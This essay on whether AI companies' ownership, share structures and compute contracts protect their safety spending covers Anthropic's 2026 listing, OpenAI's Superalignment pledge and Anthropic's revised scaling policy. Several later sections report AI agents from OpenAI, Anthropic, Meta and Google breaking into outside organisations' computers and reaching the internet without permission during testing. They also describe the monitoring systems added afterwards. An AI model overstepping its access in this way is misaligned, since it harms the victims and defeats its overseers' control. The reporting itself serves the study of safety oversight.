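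The pressure could later shift towards profit. If revenue growth slows and profits become steadier, investors will have more reason to treat each quarter's profit as a guide to future profits, and α in Stein's equation will rise. Safety research would then look like an expense that brings in no sales, and the company's models would by then be more capable than today's.

### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

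Preliminary reports put Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%. In November, the company's amended prospectus replaced these figures with revenue of $16.96 billion, as Financial Express reported, and an adjusted margin of about 15%. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion that quarter, according to Sacra, which researches private technology companies.

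The table assumes that 5% of that compute goes to safety, which is a hypothetical figure.

| | Preliminary figures | Figures in the amended prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 11% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1.85 billion | $2.54 billion |
| 5% of the compute bill | $0.49 billion | $0.49 billion |
| The 5% as a share of adjusted operating profit | 27% | 19% |

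The hypothetical safety compute equals about a quarter of adjusted operating profit on the preliminary figures and about a fifth on the later ones. Spending on an item that makes up only one-twentieth of the compute bill can therefore determine whether a company reaches its profit target. If analysts had forecast an adjusted profit of $2.6 billion, cutting this compute by an eighth would have been enough to meet the forecast.

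The choice of profit measure matters too. Adjusted profit excludes share-based pay and the donation-matching charges. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Cutting all $493 million of hypothetical safety compute would still have left a loss of $74 million.

Cutting compute also improves adjusted profit more reliably than cutting staff. If a team costs $100 million in salaries and $100 million in shares, closing it adds only the $100 million in salaries to adjusted profit. Ending experiments that use $200 million of rented computing capacity adds the full $200 million, provided the company can stop paying for it.

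Cutting the compute used for safety often can't raise Anthropic's quarterly earnings, because long contracts fix much of its compute bill. But the $5 billion of compute Anthropic rented at short notice was a main cause of its third-quarter operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If Anthropic had moved chips from safety to other work, it could have rented fewer. If the rented chips cost at least 15% more than its average for the same computing power, the saving would have turned the loss into a profit.

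Anthropic evidently chose more compute over a better profit figure, even in its last full quarter before listing. That choice fits a company whose investors care mainly about growth. It doesn't show that safety work was protected, because the company could have used the extra compute to serve customers or develop new models.

A company short of chips would be more tempted to cut safety compute by the sales it could make than by the money it could save. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers, or about $6.85 of revenue for each dollar of that compute. At the same rate, moving $493 million of compute from safety to customers would bring in about $3.4 billion, a fifth of the third quarter's revenue. The real gain would probably be much smaller,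 since it would depend on customers waiting for capacity, and it wouldn't last if the models fell behind or caused an accident. Even a tenth of the $3.4 billion, though, would be $340 million in a single quarter.

Anthropic faces less pressure of some kinds than the companies in Stein's model. It has a large cash reserve, and its founders control just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters, so it is in no immediate danger of a cash shortage or a hostile takeover. But it pays employees partly in shares, which gives staff at every level, including safety researchers, a personal interest in the share price.

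The company also seems to have paid attention to how a single quarter would look. It moved its listing from October to November to show investors its third-quarter results, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. Advisers expected early meetings with investors to cover how safety limits might affect growth. Existing investors said releasing models more slowly wouldn't hurt near-term earnings, because demand for the current ones was so strong. That argument would be harder to make in a quarter with weak demand.

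Published forecasts are only just starting to appear. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) gives around December 14, 2026, as the expected end of the analysts' quiet period, during which banks that helped sell the shares hold back their research. It also reports that the shares rose almost 16% on the day in November when Anthropic said it would delay training its next model for safety reasons, though other good news came out at about the same time. Stein warned against reading too much into such reactions. Investors may welcome a project that managers announce, but their reaction is not evidence about the projects managers quietly drop.

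## Does an AI company's ownership and financing protect its safety spending?

Ownership can protect safety spending from investors who want it cut, but rarely from the people who run the company. Financing also matters, because a company that has promised most of its income to suppliers of computing power has less left for everything else, including safety, whoever owns it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Listed companies that want to keep control away from ordinary shareholders usually create two classes of shares, but Anthropic has five. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this structure with those of other companies.

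| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
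| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders hold their 50.1% through a single Class F share, and Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing that percentage.

The founders decide by majority how to use this share, so any four of the seven can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, its votes follow the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three were left, two people could therefore outvote every other shareholder. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven have about 61% in total when they agree.

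The trust has power over the board, but its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), and they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. If Dario Amodei cut the safety budget, the trustees would have to learn of the cut, then persuade the directors they had elected to reverse it or replace them with directors who would. This process could stop a plan to close the alignment team, but it is much too slow to stop managers from lending a safety team's chips to customers for a quarter.

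The trustees may also lack the knowledge to spot a harmful cut. The four in office in October 2026 were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look well suited to governance but not to AI safety. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that is closer to the company's decisions than the trustees are. Its members are the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

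According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if employees agree. Employees do this through their Class E shares, which they can use only for certain protections of this kind. The arrangement used to favour investors. In 2023 the trust's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the required majority would grow over time.

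The people who can now overrule the trustees have far more money at stake than the trustees do. At $83 a share, each founder's holding after the listing was worth nearly $20 billion, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Employees also receive part of their pay in shares, but many joined Anthropic because of its stance on safety, so the founders couldn't count on their support for a large cut in safety spending.

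Outside investors have much less influence. If a hedge fund bought a tenth of the Class A shares and demanded that Anthropic halve its safety research, it would have 5% of the votes and need at least four founders to support it. The fund could sell its shares in protest, which would lower the price and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares.

The founders also have little reason to cut safety work to improve a single quarter's results. In Stein's model, managers are most tempted to do this when they are about to sell many of their shares. Each Anthropic founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing, or about 1.4% of the total. If investors treat 40% of a change in profit as lasting, a manager selling that fraction would give up to $1.18 of next year's profit to gain one more dollar now, only slightly more than the $1.10 for a manager who sells nothing. The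 founders would be more tempted if they planned to sell more shares soon, or if they wanted a high share price when they made their gifts to charity.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that lists its shares must warn buyers of the risks. Anthropic warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that hurt shareholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. In an earlier draft, it warned more broadly of decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported. Anthropic was thus telling investors that some of its safety spending might never pay off, whereas companies often defend such spending as an investment that eventually will.

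These warnings give managers legal protection, because an investor who bought shares after reading them would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden the possible cost of postponing a model. But the warnings don't commit Anthropic to spending anything on safety, and it could halve its safety research without contradicting them.

Anthropic also gave investors reasons to expect it to move fast. Mowshowitz reports that its main business plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. It also said that it wouldn't slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the rest of the industry to join any wider effort to control the pace. Executives arguing over a safety budget could therefore cite the same prospectus for either side.

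### OpenAI

An AI company's board can have all the formal power it needs and still be unable to enforce a decision, as happened at OpenAI. Until 2025 a non-profit board controlled the company and had no duty to increase investors' profits. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares, pressed the board to bring him back, and he returned after five days, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*), and the board couldn't run the company without them.

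The same non-profit was in charge when the Superalignment team failed to get the chips it had been counting on.

In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint every director. The Foundation owned about 26% of the company at that point, and Microsoft about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, but agreed not to after OpenAI accepted several conditions.

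On questions of safety or security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This condition is stricter than anything in ordinary benefit-corporation law. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must balance the two. The OpenAI Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand safety measures and stop a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

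The committee's power is better suited to stopping releases than to protecting a budget. If OpenAI's executives moved half of the compute used for alignment research to ChatGPT, no dangerous model would be awaiting release, so the committee would have nothing to block. The directors could reverse the decision if they regarded it as a safety question, but they might just as easily see it as ordinary chip allocation.

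Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied these arrangements with Idan Reiter, sees a more basic weakness. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. If the Foundation objected to a cut, most of its directors would be objecting to something they had approved or allowed as company directors. Fried doesn't expect the directors to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks a structure like this has to work for decades, under future leaders who aren't yet known.

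The attorneys general are independent of this group and could sue if OpenAI broke its promises. But OpenAI could probably shrink its research budget without breaking them, because it didn't promise to spend a particular amount.

OpenAI may list its shares too. In June 2026 it said it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus but had not decided when to list, and that "it may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A listing would give OpenAI a reason to want the 2025 conditions loosened if investors offered less for a company whose directors must ignore investors' interests on safety. Fried said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI then asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

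Investors seem willing to give up control of a company they badly want to own. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies whose shares carry unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Strong companies can demand unequal votes more easily than weak ones, so the votes may not explain the returns.

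### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind doesn't have to raise its own money. Its parent, Alphabet, made a profit of more than $100 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, so analysts would hardly notice what DeepMind spends on safety. The hypothetical $493 million of safety compute, which equalled about a fifth of Anthropic's adjusted profit in one quarter, would be about 2% of Alphabet's quarterly profit. Alphabet's managers therefore have little reason to cut safety spending to meet an earnings target.

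They also face little resistance if they want to cut safety spending for another reason. DeepMind spent years asking Google for more independence, including a legal structure like a non-profit's, because some of its leaders didn't want a single company to control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. No outside trust or foundation has a say in DeepMind's budget. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes, so they could stop a cut, but other shareholders couldn't without their support.

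A founder who controls a company can protect the spending he cares about most, which may not include safety. Meta is the clearest example. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. In 2022 investors urged him to spend much less on virtual reality, and Meta laid off 11,000 people that November. But its virtual-reality division lost $16.1 billion in 2023, up from $13.7 billion in 2022. Meta also split up its Responsible AI team in 2023, though the team must have cost a tiny fraction of what the division lost.

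Investors sometimes want more safety than the founder does. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Zuckerberg's control shielded the company from the activists' pressure. Anthropic's founders could ignore such pressure just as easily, because its public shareholders can't win a vote without the founders' support.

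Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has the fewest internal checks. It was a Nevada benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. It became part of SpaceX in early 2026 and now operates as SpaceXAI. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026 at a value of $1.765 trillion, and the listing concentrated power in Musk's hands. Musk can cut safety spending, and nobody inside the company has the votes to stop him. He can also raise it just as quickly, and a regulator or an important customer could give him a reason to.

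### When suppliers have to be paid first

None of these owners can cancel the company's existing commitments to pay for computing power. Contracts for chips can last a decade, but revenue from customers who pay by usage can fall within weeks.

The table shows a developer that plans for $10 billion of revenue in a quarter and receives 10% less. It wants to keep its profit at $0.5 billion.

| Billions of dollars | Plan | Lower revenue, fixed compute bill | Lower revenue, compute bill falls with use |
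|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Compute | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Profit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left for staff, testing, grants and everything else | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

If a company's compute bill is fixed, a 10% fall in revenue means a 29% cut in all other spending. If compute costs fell as use fell, the cut would be 11%. Wages and leases are hard to reduce within a quarter, so discretionary spending, including contracts with outside safety testers, would probably be cut most.

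Anthropic has taken on very large computing bills. Once all the capacity is available, it expects to owe SpaceXAI roughly $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and 55% of its revenue in that quarter. In November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). In April 2026 it said it would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion of computing commitments in total, far more than The New Republic's $475 billion.

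A fixed bill also makes delaying a new model out of caution look more expensive. Once the SpaceXAI contract is in full operation, it will cost Anthropic about $700 million a week, whether or not the company is training a new model. Anthropic could use the chips for something else during a delay, but it would have to cover the bill by selling older models until the new one was ready.

Amazon is unusual in being both a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it. It increased the stated value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind. Its Class N shares give it almost no votes, so it can't order Anthropic to cut safety research. But Anthropic still has to pay Amazon for chips, and the trust can't protect the safety budget from that expense.

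Anthropic held $131 billion in October 2026, enough to cover the SpaceXAI payments alone for about three and a half years. For now, it could get through several bad quarters without cutting safety work if its managers wanted to.

A fall in demand might help some safety teams. If customers use Claude less, Anthropic still has to pay for its chips, so running safety experiments on the idle ones would add little cost. The company would then have plenty of compute for safety but less money for the researchers who use it. When demand is strong, the company has more money but few spare chips. A safety budget fixed only in dollars or only in chips would therefore protect safety work during only part of this cycle.

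### Do foundation-owned companies think further ahead?

Denmark offers the best evidence, because charitable foundations control several of its largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared companies like these with others and found that foundations kept their stakes for longer than other owners. The companies they owned replaced managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive.

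This supports the idea that mission-protecting owners lead a company to plan further ahead. A manager who expects to stay for ten years has more reason to pay for research that takes five, and Cohn and Wardlaw's findings on workplace injuries suggest that low debt is good for safety. But Thomsen and colleagues didn't measure safety spending. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since founders tend to leave a company to a foundation when it is already stable and successful.

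AI developers are financed very differently from these companies. A Danish foundation can be patient partly because its company grows from its own profits and needs little outside money. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enormous sums from investors and promised much of their future income to chip suppliers.

The OpenAI Foundation resembles a Danish foundation more closely than Anthropic's trust does, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and appoints the board. Anthropic's trust has no financial stake in the company, so its trustees have no financial interest in the share price. Much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth, which also pays for its grants, depends on the value of the company it oversees.

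Novo Nordisk shows how such a stake can matter. Its foundation, which holds about three-quarters of the votes, decided in October 2025 that the board was changing the business too slowly. By then the share price had more than halved and the company had announced 9,000 job cuts. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over. The foundation may well have been right, but even an owner with a horizon of decades had become impatient about sales of weight-loss drugs.

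There is less evidence on benefit corporations. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) found that ordinary, profit-seeking venture capital firms were investing significant amounts in them. This is encouraging for developers that need to raise money, but it also suggests that these investors didn't expect the legal status to reduce their returns much. If so, the status probably doesn't regularly make companies give up profit.

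Benefit corporations haven't always met even modest duties. Murray (2015) found that fewer than a tenth of the early benefit corporations it checked had published the public benefit reports that state laws required. The companies it checked were mostly small and had few people watching them. Anthropic has many more observers, but Delaware law requires it to report to its shareholders only once every two years and doesn't say that the report must include safety spending.

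### Can anyone enforce the directors' duties?

Critics of benefit corporations say that a duty to balance profit against a public purpose is too vague to enforce. Delaware's law supports this criticism, because directors meet the duty if they have no personal conflict of interest and make an informed decision that a person of sound judgment could have approved. A board that halved safety research after reading a report on the costs and benefits would very probably meet this duty.

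Only shareholders can sue under this law, not the people a dangerous model might harm. Shareholders in a private company need at least 2% of the shares to sue, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. At Anthropic's listing price, that is about 24,100 shares. A charity worried about AI could afford that, so the listing has made a lawsuit much easier to bring, though not much easier to win. No court seems ever to have ordered a benefit corporation to spend more on its purpose.

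A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Since 2020, Delaware has let such companies become ordinary corporations with board approval and a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless their charters require more. At Anthropic, this would normally require support from both the founders and the board, where the trust has chosen most of the directors.

Defenders reply that the duty is more useful for defending safety spending than for forcing companies to do it. The founders of Craigslist, a classified-ads website that charged for very few ads, had taken steps to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from changing the site's culture after they died. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down one of these measures, because directors of an ordinary company can't openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. Directors of a benefit corporation have a much better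 answer to a shareholder who complains that they spend too much on safety. But ordinary directors already have wide freedom over yearly budgets, so this protection matters most when someone tries to buy the company or change its purpose.

A second reply is that Anthropic doesn't rely on the courts, because its trustees can remove directors without proving that anyone broke the law. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the trustees are independent and have no financial interest in the company. Critics doubt that the trustees will use their power. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the view that the trust and the board are weak, secretive and open to investors' influence, and that competition and the need to raise money drive the company's decisions. Part of this criticism is weaker since the listing, which made the voting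 rules public and gave investors very little say. But outsiders still can't see whether a trustee has ever questioned a decision to take chips away from a safety team.

Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite danger, that guardians will lose their power by using it. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. As part of the deal, Unilever accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, and several US states then sold Unilever investments worth nearly $1 billion in total. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company.

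Fried told Gioino in June 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus, that the company's structure was better because investors could abolish the trust if it went too far. Knowing this, the trustees would push the company in a certain direction without risking a fight. The same reasoning now applies to the founders and employees, whose support the trustees have to keep. Founders and employees are less likely than a pension fund to object to safety research, but more likely to have made the decision that the trustees want to reverse.

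Other founders have not copied the idea so far. Ilya Sutskever, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Mira Murati, who took part in the decisions to refuse the team compute, both left OpenAI to start AI companies. Neither set up a body that could overrule investors.

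## What happened when AI companies promised or moved resources to safety?

OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team anything close to the compute it had promised, according to people who knew the team's work. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. In 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, both companies moved compute, staff and time to safety. Their executives could reverse most of those moves without asking anyone outside the company.

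### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, meaning the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of compute to have it do the research. OpenAI would also deliberately train badly behaved models to check whether its tests caught them. Jan Leike, who led this work with Ilya Sutskever, said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

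OpenAI's 20% promise covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023, so chips it bought later did not increase the amount promised. The compute was for the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than for the Superalignment team alone. OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute, so it could count their work too. But it described this effort as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models, so it couldn't fairly count a filter for ChatGPT.

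One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. A New Yorker investigation found that the team received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

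Such a low figure could be consistent with OpenAI planning to provide most of the compute in the last year. But the team would have needed to know about that plan to schedule its experiments. Executives also kept refusing its requests for extra chips, and the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

Most of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company after Altman returned. In their view, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it chips. But one source said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would mean the public promise never got it the chips it needed.

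Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team. At least six other safety researchers had left the company in the preceding months.

The people who knew whether OpenAI was keeping its promise had a financial reason to stay quiet. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that, if they criticised the company, let it take back shares they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never used this clause and was removing it.

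### How the new wording changed the sum

In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to control future ones. On August 1, 2024, Altman restated the pledge to match this emphasis, writing that OpenAI had committed in July 2023 to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduces the post but wrongly summarises the commitment as "up to 20%".

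Altman's version left out the July 2023 cut-off and the four-year term, and widened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to any safety work.

The table illustrates how much difference this could make if OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year, all of it secured by July 2023, and its compute then doubled every year.

| Version of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
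|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 wording, read as 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2023 wording, read as 20% a year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 2024 wording, 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI promised 15 times as much compute as under the least generous reading of the 2023 wording, and almost four times as much as under the most generous one. But research on superintelligence could still get less. If filters, testing and other safety work on current products already used 18% of OpenAI's compute, the company could keep its 2024 promise by adding 2%, or 30 units over the four years. Under the most generous reading of the 2023 promise, superintelligence research would have received 80 units. If the existing work already used 20%, OpenAI wouldn't have to add anything.

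The 2023 promise also gets easier to keep as the company grows. In the example, the compute promised over four years totals 80 units, a tenth of the fourth year's compute, so OpenAI could deliver it all by using all its chips for about five weeks that year. The original term runs until July 2027, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures showing whether it has kept either version.

More compute would also be of limited use without researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 people remained of the about 30 who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can). This is one former employee's estimate, but he gave it in the same month as Altman's post.

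### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its best-known promise, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic said it would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and delay the release of any model it found too risky until it had strong enough safeguards. The policy sorted models by risk into AI Safety Levels, with the systems of the time at level 2 and the next riskier group at level 3.

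Anthropic had changed parts of this policy well before 2026. For example, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, but had not defined it in the promised detail when it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025. It used those protections because tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons.

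An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that it had specified in its current policy which abilities would put a model at level 4. Obsolete replied that Anthropic had originally also promised tests to warn that a model was getting close to that level. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but not in its main list of revisions.

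In February 2026 Anthropic went much further and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that month that, under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would stop development for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It would replace the fixed rule with published plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing would achieve little if its competitors didn't pause too. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company couldn't build some of the safeguards for the most capable models by itself.

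Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that he understood the reasons but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, but this was also true of the old version, which the company has now rewritten.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it would excuse too much. Every safety measure that takes time helps a rival, so the same reasoning could justify shorter testing or a weaker filter. A promise to pause also matters most when rivals are close, because managers are most tempted to carry on then. In Anthropic's defence, it withdrew the promise openly, and anyone can compare the old and new texts. OpenAI never formally withdrew its 20% pledge, so outsiders had to learn from anonymous staff that the team hadn't received the compute.

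### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), who saw the messages and reported on them in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

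OpenAI did much of what they had asked for after the break-in. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and continued with smaller ones. A new monitoring system for the riskiest work added about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covered, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it wouldn't pass that cost on to customers.

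The break-in was only one cause of the slowdown. On August 7, after tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. The framework is voluntary, but it gave executives a reason to slow down that didn't depend on an accident.

In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had again reached the public internet without permission, the first such case since it had taken preventive measures. It then paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. During the pause, OpenAI took a quarter of its engineers off other projects to close security holes, according to a German newspaper report relayed by news.at's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt*. On September 28 it halted the rollout of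 its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

*OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety and now monitored every training run. Chen blamed the known break-ins on a few experimental models and a flawed testing method that OpenAI had used in May and June and had since abandoned. The September incident weakens this defence because it happened after the changes.

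David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, argued after leaving that the company fixes safety problems only once they appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The emails support his claim because executives refused closer monitoring when it threatened a release date, then funded it after an accident. NASA also made its largest changes to safety funding only after it lost the space shuttle Columbia.

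OpenAI wasn't the only developer with this problem. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, each during a test or evaluation. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed its own three cases in September, about four months after they happened, when the Wall Street Journal asked about them. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard each company looked.

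### What the 2026 percentages mean

OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead is a much smaller commitment than its 20% pledge. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 40 of them for work that the monitors cover. With a 20% overhead, every 10 units of covered work need another 2 for monitoring. If the developer can't get more chips, the 40 units have to be split between the work, which gets 33.3, and monitoring, which gets 6.7. Monitoring then takes 6.7% of the developer's total compute and slows the covered work by a sixth.

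| Share of compute that the monitors cover | Share of all compute used for monitoring |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 6.7% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

In August OpenAI applied the monitoring system to its riskiest work. Chen's comments might suggest that it later monitored every training run just as thoroughly, which would have raised the cost a good deal. It may instead have used a cheaper version for ordinary runs.

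Chen's 5% to 10% may include this monitoring, so adding OpenAI's two figures together could count the same chips twice. In the example, a developer whose only change was to monitor 40% of its work would already have moved 6.7% of its compute to safety. Chen's figure also measures the change in safety's share of compute, not the total share. A company that went from 1% to 8% and one that went from 15% to 22% would both have moved 7% of their compute.

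Even so, 5% to 10% is a lot for a company of OpenAI's size. In the earlier example, that would be 40 to 80 units in the fourth year alone, while the 2023 promise was worth 20 to 80 units over all four years. But the shift would have to last a full year to reach 40 to 80 units, and monitoring today's agents is different work from the research that OpenAI promised in 2023.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay published by OpenAI that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This goes further than Anthropic's February policy because it doesn't depend on the company having a lead. But Pachocki gave no threshold in that sentence, so OpenAI decides what "as needed" means.

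### Anthropic's delay and staff moves

In August Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to Constantin. On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. This moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He also said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

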